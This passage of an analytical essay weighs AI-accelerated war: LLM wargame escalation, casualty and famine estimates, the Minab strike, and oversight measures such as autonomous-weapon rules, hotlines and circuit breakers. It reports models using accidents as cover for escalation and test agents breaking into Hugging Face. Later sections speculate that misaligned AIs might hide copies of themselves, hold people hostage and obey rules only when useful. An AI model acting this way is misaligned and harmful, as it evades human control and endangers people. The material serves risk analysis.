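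| Payne, deadline | Lead a nuclear power for 12 to 20 turns | 100% of games |
| Touchent | Win a game against an opponent that cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

These results are less contradictory than they look, partly because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2% chance of using them on each turn would do so at least once in about 55% of 40-turn games. The same arithmetic applies to a fast war, in which machines might make thousands of decisions in an hour. A rate of serious mistakes that looks tolerable for one decision might not be tolerable for the whole war.

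The consequences of using nuclear weapons also differ between tests. In Touchent's game, nuclear use guaranteed victory without any penalty, while most states in real crises would have to worry about retaliation. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that a more abstract game can also leave less room for moral judgement. A claim that AI models do or don't escalate therefore means little without a description of the game. Good behaviour in one test is weak evidence that a model would behave well in a crisis with a deadline.

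### How much comes from interaction

Jensen and colleagues measured only escalation by choice, as did Touchent, because no opponent could react to the models' answers. Rivera and colleagues, like Payne, measured a mixture of escalation by choice and escalation caused by interaction. A researcher could separate the two by running a model against an opponent that never escalates and then against another model. Any extra escalation in the second set of games would come from the interaction.

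Payne's games hint that a model's behavior in a crisis may depend on its opponent. GPT-5.2 played the same alliance crisis twice, once against itself and once against Claude. When it played itself, neither side used nuclear weapons in 40 turns. When it played Claude, the fighting escalated to a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland, and the game ended after 19 turns. This compares only two games, though, and copies of the same model don't always avoid nuclear weapons. When Claude played itself, it used them by turn four, and the game ended by turn seven.

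Models might judge each other's intentions better than governments do. Rendall and colleagues note the hope that AI would be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead people to misjudge an enemy, but they warn that it might also miss things people grasp intuitively. Payne found that the models usually predicted one another's moves fairly well but failed at the most important moments. In two games with deadlines, just before all-out nuclear war, Gemini expected GPT-5.2 to stop short of a nuclear attack. In one of those games, Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2's record of bluffing might hide a real strike.

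The accidents in Payne's games come closest to a test of flash war, since they escalate a crisis without anyone choosing it. If 20 moves each carry a 10% risk of an accident, there is an 88% chance of at least one. Payne reports accidents in 86% of the games, but this frequency follows from a rule he wrote, so it isn't evidence of how often real systems would fail. Some models' attempts to exploit their own accidents are more informative. Claude, for example, reasoned that its opponent would think an accident was part of a plan, which would give cover for a deliberate escalation.

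### From a chat model to a weapon

The models in these tests were general-purpose chat models that reasoned in words about alliances, reputation and threats. The software that controls an interceptor or a drone swarm does a much narrower job, such as sorting radar tracks and assigning weapons, and it may have only seconds to do it. Payne's results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether two such controllers would trigger attacks by each other, which is the central question about flash war. None of these experiments varied how fast the players had to decide.

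The tests are more relevant to models that summarise intelligence or suggest options to commanders, as Claude reportedly did during the Iran war. But Jensen and colleagues point out that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare models they tested. The outcome would also depend on how the people supervising the system treated its advice.

In each of these experiments, the researchers gave the model a country to lead or advise and told it what was at stake, so none of them tested two AI systems acting for their own goals. GPT-5.2's willingness to lose games that had no deadline suggests that tendencies from training can persist even when they conflict with the assigned role. But a misaligned system's own goals might not show in how it plays an assigned role.

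The closest match to an AI system that expects a rival to delete it may be GPT-5.2 on turn 19, when it was playing a government that expected its enemy to overthrow it. The AI system might gamble in a similar way. But it could also have options that the models in Payne's simulation lacked, such as hiding copies of itself, which would make losing less final and a desperate attack less tempting.

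## How many people a short AI war would kill

A war's length alone is a poor guide to how many people it kills. On the night of 9–10 March 1945, American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo in under three hours, about a hundred times as many as died in the ten-week Falklands War. Kenneth Payne's simulated wars ended when the game stopped, but most of the deaths from a real nuclear exchange would probably come after the exchange was over.

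The toll depends on the intensity of the fighting, how long it lasts, how many people each attack reaches and what happens afterwards:

deaths = (strikes per day × days × deaths per strike) + deaths afterwards

If a military has 30,000 missiles and drones and each one kills two people, they kill 60,000 whether it fires them over three days or 300. Duration matters mainly by changing those two numbers. A longer war gives factories time to make more weapons, but it also gives people time to flee. In a very short war, nearly everyone would still be at home. If a tenth of a city's remaining population leaves each day, 73% are still there after three days and 4% after 30.

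### Why speed might spare people

A short war leaves less time to mobilise. The First World War drew in more than 60 million soldiers over four years and killed roughly nine million of them. The only soldiers who could die in a war that ended within a week would be those already serving and within range of enemy weapons.

Machines could also replace many of those soldiers. During the Iran war, an uncrewed boat rescued downed pilots for the first time on record, according to Global Security Review's *Beyond the Body Count* (2026). Matthew Fecteau, the US Army officer who wrote it, calls sparing troops an undeniable humanitarian gain. But robots still need mechanics, analysts and supply staff, and missiles can reach the bases where these people work. If the workers stay crowded on a few bases, robots shift the danger more than they remove it. Fecteau also thinks a government that loses fewer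 soldiers may find it easier to start or prolong a war, which would add to the death toll.

The argument from precision has the best historical support. Paul Scharre told 80,000 Hours that bombers in the Second World War had to drop enormous amounts of explosive to hit one bridge or factory, and devastated the surrounding city. Satellite- and laser-guided bombs reduced this destruction and changed people's expectations. In American debates about drone strikes, many people came to expect no civilian deaths at all, which would have made little sense in 1945.

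A little mathematics shows how large the change was. If half of all bombs land within a distance *C* of the aim point, and misses scatter evenly in every direction in the usual bell-curve pattern, the chance that one bomb lands within a distance *R* is:

1 − 0.5^((*R*/*C*)²)

Suppose a bomb has to land within 15 metres of its target to destroy it. If half of all bombs land within one kilometre of the target, a commonly quoted figure for American bombers in the Second World War, each bomb has about one chance in 6,400 of destroying it. An attacker would need about 6,400 bombs on average for each success, and nearly all of them would fall on something else. If half land within ten metres, each bomb has a 79% chance.

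Scharre thinks AI could further reduce civilian deaths in war, because people kill many civilians through error and imprecision. He compares this to self-driving cars, which might save lives on the road. He adds that the effect depends on whether a military is trying to spare civilians, and some deliberately kill them.

### The Gatling gun

The American inventor Richard Gatling hoped during the Civil War that a faster gun would save lives. He reasoned that if one soldier could do the shooting of a hundred, countries would need much smaller armies and fewer men would face battle and disease. His hand-cranked gun was a forerunner of the machine gun, which helped kill huge numbers of soldiers in the trenches of the First World War. Scharre uses the story to warn against expecting robots to fight bloodless battles.

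Gatling was right that a gun firing a hundred times as fast would let an army send one soldier in place of a hundred, but wrong that governments would use it to send fewer soldiers. They used it to fire more, and conscription and railways let them send far larger armies than before.

The comparison is weaker for robots in one respect, because a machine gun needed a crew and fired at people, while a drone that destroys another drone kills nobody. Replacing soldiers on both sides could therefore clear people from part of the battlefield. Scharre doubts that it would clear them all, because jamming makes long-range control unreliable and some operators would have to stay near the front. He also believes that people will have to suffer before wars end, which suggests that the fighting would move towards wherever people remained.

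Whether precise weapons reduce civilian deaths also depends on how many strikes a military chooses to launch. If AI cuts civilian deaths per strike to a fifth and the military then launches ten times as many strikes, civilian deaths double.

### The school at Minab

The best-documented case of civilian harm from fast, AI-assisted targeting happened on 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, when two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former US officials, reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media gave a total of 182, according to KEYT.

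The school building was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the rest of the compound, and satellite images from 2018 show a football pitch and markings for children's games. An American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, the note went into a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as military.

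Speed removed some of the remaining chances to catch the mistake. In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare lists of proposed targets, and the Maven targeting software did much of that work in minutes, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had cut the teams that look for risks to civilians, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. Some officers expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence. Officials found no evidence that it had malfunctioned or picked the school by itself, and its maker, Palantir, said the company was not responsible for the underlying data. Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform carried repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab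 school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Most of this comes from anonymous officials. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the Pentagon had not formally released its findings more than 120 days after the strike. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime.

Minab is good evidence that fast targeting can leave an old mistake uncorrected until launch. It is weaker evidence that AI caused the deaths, because people had already missed the mistake during years of slow work, including later reviews of the building. The time saved also seems to have had little value. Spending ten more minutes on each of the 1,000 targets struck that day would have taken about 167 hours, or one day's work for 20 analysts.

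Better aim would not prevent this kind of error, since both missiles went where planners had sent them. Suppose that one target in 1,000 is actually a school or something similar. A campaign against 13,000 targets, the number the United States struck in Iran in 38 days, would then include 13 such mistakes. AI reduces the total only if it cuts the error rate by a larger factor than it raises the number of strikes. Palantir has since added tools that check for reasons to disqualify a target, and they have reportedly found some anomalies, so AI might lower the error rate when a military uses it for that purpose.

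How much civilian harm a military accepts is a separate choice from how accurate its weapons are. CNA's commentary cites Israeli intelligence sources who said that the targeting systems Israel used in Gaza allowed up to 100 civilian casualties, and occasionally more, for a strike on one suspected Hamas fighter. A perfectly accurate machine would apply a limit like that faster and more often.

The commentary also gives the Iranian health ministry's early count of more than 1,200 civilians killed in Iran. If that count is roughly right, more than a tenth of them died at the school. The total is still very low by Second World War standards for a campaign that hit thousands of targets, which supports Scharre's argument about precision.

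### Hours of fighting and years of famine

A nuclear exchange is the clearest example of a short war that could go on killing people after the fighting stops. Missiles cross from one continent to another in about half an hour, so the attacks could be over within hours, but the famine afterwards could last for years.

Burning cities would produce soot, and the heat of large fires could carry some of it into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would otherwise wash it out. The soot would spread around the world and block sunlight, reducing temperatures and rainfall. Crops would fail even in countries that no warhead had hit.

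*Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026), a review written for a United Nations panel, describes how Xia and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in 2022. They combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to work out how many people would have no food two years after wars of different sizes. These are three of their cases:

| War | Weapons that hit cities | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
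|---|---|---|---|
| Small war between India and Pakistan | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| Large war between India and Pakistan | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| War between the United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The last figure is about 80% of the 6.7 billion people in the study. In that case, the air over cropland cools by up to about 15°C, and the main crops provide around 90% fewer calories three or four years after the war. In each case, famine threatens roughly nine to fifteen times as many people as the explosions kill. The two columns can't be added, because the famine estimate does not subtract people who have already died.

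The simulated wars last a week, but carrying out the same attacks in an hour would produce the same soot and almost the same famine. The number of deaths would depend much more on what the warheads hit than on how long the war lasted. An attack confined to missile silos in open country would probably produce less soot than one on cities, though it could spread more radioactive fallout.

The famine estimates also depend heavily on what people do after the war. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, that half of the grain now fed to animals goes to people, and that each country feeds as many people as it can and gives the rest nothing. Under these assumptions, the large India–Pakistan war could leave 2.5 billion people without food. If the world instead shared food equally, wasted none and ate all the grain it now feeds to animals, the same harvest would be enough for everyone.

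Equal sharing is the most optimistic case. Jehn describes later modelling in which continued trade and rapid adaptation could prevent many, and potentially all, of the famine deaths. Food could come from seaweed, greenhouses and protein that microbes make in tanks. But other research suggests that even a smaller nuclear war would disrupt trade severely, and in the rice crisis of 2007–2008 countries restricted exports in response to a far smaller shock. Jehn wrote the review with help from ALLFED, an organisation that works on emergency foods, so the review's optimistic claims about them deserve some caution.

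Scientists disagree more about the soot. A team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated that much less would reach the upper atmosphere. Jehn notes that other researchers cannot easily get the team's data and code to check the result. Critics, in turn, say the scientists whose work underlies Xia's estimates made pessimistic assumptions. Published estimates of how well modern cities would burn vary so widely that some imply a nuclear winter is impossible and others that it is certain.

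The forum essay *That one apocalyptic nuclear famine paper is bunk* disputes the temperature and harvest figures in Xia's study. The climate model produced the cooling, so it was not simply assumed, but the criticism of the harvest figures has some merit because the study leaves out switching to hardier crops. Another forum analysis, *Famine deaths due to the climatic effects of nuclear war*, estimates 392 million famine deaths if at least 1,070 nuclear weapons explode in attacks. That is about a sixth of Xia's figure for 500 weapons, even though the analysis also assumes that food trade stops, but it is still several times the death toll of the Second World War.

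In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent assessment of the environmental effects of nuclear war (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). In *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the National Academies committee found the largest uncertainties at the start and end of the causal chain, in how cities burn and how people respond, and warned that uncertainty builds up along the way. If the true values of the soot, the cooling and the lost harvest could each be half or double the best estimate, and the effects multiply, the final estimate could be anywhere from an eighth of the central figure to eight times it. The committee wanted researchers to run several models on the same cases and compare them. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study*, it also asked for more work on the full range of outcomes and less on the extremes.

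Xia's exact estimates are therefore unreliable. The broader conclusion is much more reliable, because even in the low estimate, hunger in the following years kills far more people than any previous war has.

### Power, water and food

Losing infrastructure could produce a similar pattern without nuclear weapons. Water pumps, hospitals, refrigerators and fuel stations all need electricity. Backup generators typically have fuel for a few days. After that, people begin to run short of clean water and medicine, and later of food, as deliveries fail.

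The 1991 Gulf War, which lasted 43 days, is a partial example. Beth Daponte, an American demographer, estimated in 1993 that the fighting directly killed about 3,500 Iraqi civilians and that about 111,000 later deaths resulted from the war's effects on health, largely because damaged power stations could no longer run water and sewage plants. Economic sanctions made these problems worse, and Iraqi mortality figures from the period are disputed, so the split between causes is uncertain.

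The death toll depends on how long the damage lasts. Hackers cut power to western Ukraine for about six hours in 2015, which was mostly an inconvenience. An attack that destroyed large transformers could leave regions without reliable power for months or years. AI might make either kind of attack easier, but destroying transformers would kill many more people, even if both attacks took only minutes.

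Some of this damage has already occurred in Iran. In March 2026 the head of the UN fact-finding mission told the Human Rights Council that strikes had hit oil depots and a plant that turns seawater into drinking water, and caused "severe harm" to civilians (UN Geneva, *HRC 61*, 2026).

Jehn cites estimates that losing fertiliser, pesticides and other supplies after a nuclear war could cut food production by up to 70%, partly in addition to the losses from cooling. The world stores only about nine months of food. A non-nuclear war would have to destroy industry in many countries to do comparable damage, and nobody has measured what a coordinated attack on several national power grids would do.

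### When misaligned AI systems fight

Two misaligned AI systems would have different reasons than two governments for harming or sparing people. There is no data on such a war, so everything that follows relies on argument.

An attack on 20 data centres with a few hundred staff each might kill several thousand bystanders. If the loser has hidden copies of itself on other people's computers, the winner may then try to stop them by shutting down networks and power for whole countries. If the search for copies lasted weeks, these shutdowns could kill far more people than the opening attack.

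People could also become targets because of their work. As long as an AI system depends on human engineers to run its power stations and repair its chips, it has a reason to protect them, and its rival has the same reason to attack them. If robots could do this work, people would be safer from deliberate attack, but neither system would lose anything by letting them starve.

In one scenario in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, most people starve without any war, and without anyone setting out to kill them. Machines take over the economy, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. A war between AI systems could speed this up, because each side would want as much land and energy as possible for its own production.

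Famine would also deter an AI system less than a government, because a leader who starts a nuclear war has to expect hunger at home, while an AI system does not need food. A nuclear war could still damage the system's chips and power supply, kill workers it needed, and produce soot that reduced the output of its solar panels. These risks might be enough to rule out nuclear weapons, but they would shrink as the system built better-protected supplies and replaced its workers.

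One side could also use people as hostages. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens and keeps the vaccine to bargain with. The bargaining fails, and most people die within months. Humans run the company, but a misaligned system could make the same threat. It would have little force against a rival that neither needed people nor cared about them. It would work best against a system that did care, so having a fairly well-meaning AI in the war could give its opponent more reason to target people.

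Scharre finds AI-designed biological weapons more worrying than drone swarms. With these weapons too, a very short war could have a high toll. If a release infects 1,000 people and the total doubles every three days, more than eight million people will have caught the disease after 39 days, even if the war ended on the first day.

### A quick war, a long war or a deal

The outcome for humanity depends on how many people die during the conflict and who holds power when it ends. Each route to a single winner or a merger could leave people in a different position.

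| Path | Deaths during the conflict | Who probably holds power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quick war | Thousands if attacks stay on data centres, up to billions if they spread to cities or food supplies | One AI system, with most of the world's industry intact |
| Long war | Probably more, through hunger, blackouts and newly built weapons | One weakened system, several rivals, or people in some places |
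| Deal without fighting | Few or none | A merged system or a partnership, with all industry intact |

A deal would cause the fewest deaths during the conflict, and a long war would usually cause the most. Deaths afterwards could easily reverse that order. With about eight billion people alive, each percentage point of risk that whoever ends up in power kills everyone, or lets everyone die, adds about 80 million expected deaths.

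Suppose a quick war kills 10 million people and leaves a 50% chance that the winner later causes everyone else to die. The expected death toll is about four billion. A deal that killed nobody would be worse if it raised that chance above about 50.1%, and a long war that killed 500 million people would be better if it lowered the chance below about 47%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to estimate the real ones, but they illustrate that a modest difference in how the final power treats people could outweigh a very large difference in war deaths. The comparison also leaves out what life would be like for survivors under a system they could not influence.

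A deal would arguably also be best for people afterwards. Keeping people alive would take a tiny share of a powerful AI system's resources, so a system that cared about humanity even slightly might ask for it in negotiations. Suppose each of two systems independently has a 20% chance of caring that much. If they fight, the chance that the winner cares is 20%. If they merge on terms that respect both sets of goals, the chance that at least one cares is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

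This calculation assumes that the two chances are independent. Two systems trained in similar ways might have the same attitude to people, and the chance would then stay close to 20%. The benefit also disappears if one system insists on a goal that human survival gets in the way of.

The misaligned ending of *AI 2027* illustrates the danger of a peace deal between AIs. Two rival systems agree to a treaty and design a new AI to enforce it. That AI builds up its industry while people enjoy the results, then kills nearly all of them with engineered diseases once they are in its way. The treaty prevents the deaths a war would have caused, but it also leaves humanity without a rival AI to turn to.

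A long war might give people more opportunity to bargain, since each system could need their labour, factories or territory. It would also expose them to more attacks and could destroy the power and food supplies they would need to act independently. People would have the most to offer while both systems still needed them, and a quick victory or a deal between the systems would probably end that period sooner.

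## When humans could still intervene

People would have the most bargaining power while two warring AI systems both needed them, but their influence starts much earlier. The faster a war moves, the more depends on what people decided beforehand, because an order written a month earlier takes effect as fast as machines can carry it out, while a new order has to wait until someone has noticed a problem, understood it and reached the machines.

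### Rules on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The 2023 text requires that weapons with autonomous functions let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a commander can exercise this judgement by deciding where and when to switch a system on, without controlling the weapon manually.

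The directive does not ban weapons that choose their own targets. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, many of these weapons must pass a review by senior officials, which the department can waive. A weapon that can't stay within its set limits must also end its attack or get further instructions from its operator. This may be the most useful part of the directive for machine-speed war, because the limits work however fast the weapon is. A drone fleet allowed to fight only in one strait for two hours cannot spread a clash along a whole border. But an enemy who learns the limits can wait just outside them.

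The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, even though cyberattacks have the shortest delivery times of any kind of fighting.

The rule may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the military to adopt AI faster and reversing several of the Biden administration's oversight requirements, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives the deadline as early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or left commanders less room for judgement.

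Congress could put some of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require commanders to have "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, an existing law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress within 30 days when it waives the directive's requirements. That may discourage careless waivers in peacetime, but a war that lasted hours would be over weeks before the Pentagon had to report a waiver.

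The plans for fielding these weapons have firmer dates than the rules do. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, saying that the pace of war was changing faster than "the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*). The command is still a proposal. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a project to prepare for it by 1 October 2027, and an Army order to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and missile systems by the 2028 fiscal year. Two months after Hegseth's announcement, the project's leaders set further near-term deadlines in an internal memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

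### Promises between governments

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, the first such statement by the two countries' leaders. The statement includes no way to verify compliance, and it doesn't restrict the use of AI in the steps leading up to the decision. A president who had ten minutes to respond to an AI system's warning, and who chose from a list of options generated by AI, would still meet the statement's terms.

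Rendall and colleagues, who warn against a race to build superintelligence, doubt that every nuclear power would keep to such a limit. They think automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, and they point to the Soviet "dead hand" as a precedent. By most accounts, Soviet leaders could activate this system in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the leadership, a few officers in a bunker could send the order to launch.

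Accounts differ on how automatic the dead hand was. It may have made a hasty launch less likely, because leaders who knew that retaliation would follow even if they died had less reason to fire on the first warning.

The most recent promise covers more than nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, in November 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. A rule about major operations would also be hard to apply to a flash war, which might begin with ten drones and involve no decision that anyone would call major. Trump,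 Xi and Vladimir Putin did put in writing that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

The United Nations has been slower. Countries have spent more than ten years discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. In October 2026, 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports a weaker result from the convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November. A group of government experts has two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the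 United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and that delegates settled on the word "develop" because some objected to "negotiate".

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people directly. The ban on targeting people would do little about a war in which drones fight drones. The ban on unpredictable weapons bears more directly on flash war, but it would be hard to apply because a drone's predictability depends partly on rival software that its makers have never seen. A drone can behave exactly as they expect in every test and still set off an exchange of fire when it meets that software.

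### How long people need

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer in the bunker near Moscow that received the warning. His computer rated it highly reliable. An American missile would take about half an hour to arrive. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors, who would pass the warning up towards the people who could order a launch.

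Within minutes he reported a malfunction. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew the satellite system was new. Soviet ground radars showed nothing, though they could not detect a missile until it rose over the horizon. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had been far from certain and knew he was right only when nothing had landed after 23 minutes. Sunlight on high clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm.

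A rough calculation suggests why the number of missiles was so informative. Suppose the chance of an American first strike that night was one in 100,000, and one such strike in 100 would have opened with only five missiles. If the satellites produced a false alarm like this on one night in 1,000, a false alarm was 10,000 times as likely as a real attack of that size. Petrov reasoned along these lines without doing the calculation. A computer could do it too, if its designers had included the size of an attack as evidence.

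The Petrov case supports keeping people in charge, with some reservations. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might well have waited for the radars even if he had reported an attack. He also thought it mattered who was on shift, because his colleagues had a purely military education and he did not. The more general lesson is about timing, since people needed about 23 minutes of the missiles' 30-minute flight to be sure the alarm was false, and they had only one alarm to assess.

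Working out who is behind an attack can take much longer. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's August account, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that about 700 agents had taken part.

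The attack took three days, and tracing it took until nine days after it began. In the border cascade described earlier, with one response an hour, nine days would allow 216 rounds. People would notice missile strikes much sooner, and a military on alert would watch its own systems more closely than a company running a test. But in other ways this attack was easier to trace than one in a war between states. OpenAI held the records of what its agents had done, and neither company was trying to mislead the other, whereas investigators in a war would need records from an enemy.

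### Whether human approval still means anything

James Lacey expects any military that keeps people in the loop to lose. The Cipher Brief article argues that a reviewer who repeats the machine's work uses up most of the time the military hoped to save, while one who just accepts the result protects nobody. It accepts, however, that people still catch some obvious errors and that their corrections help to train the software.

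*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) cites research in which people in high-stakes settings accepted automated advice 60–80% of the time even when it was clearly wrong. The figure is second-hand and probably varies a lot between tasks. At that rate, a reviewer checking a list of 1,000 targets with ten mistakes would let six to eight of them through. A second reviewer who checked the list independently and accepted mistakes at the same rate would reduce that to roughly four to six. The second reviewer would help much less if both looked at the same screen and trusted the same database.

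Hurried approval is therefore useful, but less so than the phrase "in the loop" suggests. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with people. Such limits would also make clear where human judgement is worth the delay.

Human approval often adds little delay. A one-minute approval, for example, adds about 3% to the time a long-range missile strike takes. A military that approves thousands of strikes can hire more reviewers to work in parallel. More reviewers can't help when a single response has to happen within seconds, so the claim that a state with people in the loop will lose is strongest in those cases and weak for most of the rest of a war.

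Better sensors can also give people more time to decide. In the earlier example, a ship's radar could not see a low-flying missile until it was 27 kilometres away, which left 90 seconds. A radar on an aircraft can see much further over the horizon. If it spots the same missile at 150 kilometres, the crew has more than eight minutes, and could take two of them to decide and still have six left. An attacker would respond by firing from closer in, using faster missiles or shooting down the aircraft. Commanders might also use the earlier warning to shoot sooner rather than think longer. They have more dependable time to decide when they can safely wait, which is why a secure second strike does more for human control of nuclear weapons than a faster warning system does.

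A reasonable division of labour would let machines decide when a weapon arrives within seconds and the effects stay local, as with a missile heading for a ship. People would decide anything that widened the war, such as attacking a new country, a new kind of target or a nuclear command system. These decisions usually involve moving forces or choosing distant targets, so a few minutes of deliberation would do little harm. The division is hardest to maintain in cyberspace, where code that starts in one network can widen a war by itself. The Cipher Brief treats cyber as an easier area in which to give machines more freedom, because cyberattacks put fewer lives directly at risk. That is true of most cyberattacks, but not of one that disables a rival's nuclear command links.

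### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts automated activity when it moves too far or too fast. In the 2010 flash crash, a five-second pause worked because one exchange could halt trading for everyone. Nobody can stop both sides in a war, so each side would have to program its own pause and accept the risk that the enemy would keep shooting.

The table uses Lanchester's equations to estimate the losses a force takes if it stops firing while 1,000 enemy units continue, depending on how many targets each enemy unit destroys per hour.

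| Targets destroyed per enemy unit per hour | Losses in a five-second pause | Losses in a five-minute pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Less than 1 | 8 |
| 1 | 1 | 83 |
| 10 | 14 | 833 |

A force of 1,000 that paused for five minutes would lose little of its strength in the slowest of these fights and nearly all of it in the fastest. A five-second pause would cause few losses in any of the three, but no person can understand a battle in five seconds. Such a short pause could help only if the software on both sides used it to stop reacting to each other, as the trading programs did.

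Limiting the size of each response is probably a better idea. In the earlier cascade, each side answered with one and a half times the force it had faced, and the tenth response involved about 577 drones. If one side instead limits itself to four-fifths of the force it faces, and the other carries on as before, the tenth response involves about 25 drones. The clash still grows, but slowly enough that people might have time to intervene. One side can adopt this rule alone and in secret, and it works at machine speed. It would work poorly against an enemy that had really decided to invade, so people would need a quick way to lift it.

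### Hotlines and the US-China channel

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between their capitals in 1963. During the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before, Washington had needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. People using a hotline would be too slow to stop the opening minutes of a flash war, but it could matter a great deal in the hours that followed, when governments would be choosing whether to continue.

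Intervening by phone also requires the other side to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for incidents involving AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that a wider dialogue on AI would meet by November. The White House described the channel as one for "SI incidents" and China's State Council as one for "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing the channel so that either could promptly warn the other about a serious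 incident, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* gives a similar account.

The channel would be most useful if a government lost control of its own system and needed to tell the other that it had not ordered an attack. But the government would first have to know that its system was responsible. OpenAI needed nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and a warning delayed that long would come too late to prevent a short war.

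A government that called to say its attack was an accident would also have to be believed, and one that had ordered the attack could make the same claim. Suppose the victim thinks there is a 30% chance that the attack was deliberate. If a deliberate attacker would claim an accident four times out of five, and a government that had really suffered an accident would always call, the call lowers that chance only to about 26%. If the caller also hands over codes that let the victim disable the attacking drones, which only one deliberate attacker in 20 would do, the chance falls to about 2%. The evidence that the two governments agree to exchange could therefore matter more than the phone line itself, and they would have to agree on it before a crisis, because neither would improvise such a handover in ten minutes.

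### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union, whose warships had been harassing each other, signed an agreement on incidents at sea. It required captains to keep their distance, avoid simulated attacks and signal what they were about to do. In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

In the example of the disputed strait, where one state's drones misclassified the other's jamming as an attack, such an agreement could require drones to keep two kilometres apart and state that jamming alone does not justify opening fire. Each government would write the rules into its software, so they would apply at machine speed, and neither would have to reveal the rest of its code. Each could also see whether the other's drones kept their distance.

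An attacker could exploit the drone agreement by following every rule until its drones were in position. The 1972 agreement had the same weakness and still reduced dangerous encounters, largely because neither navy wanted a collision to start a war. Its annual meetings also let officers raise complaints. The rules for drones would need more frequent revision, because a software update could change how a whole fleet behaves overnight.

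### What misaligned systems would honour

All of these brakes depend on the machines following the rules their governments give them. A misaligned AI system would follow those rules only as long as it benefited from doing so or could not avoid it.

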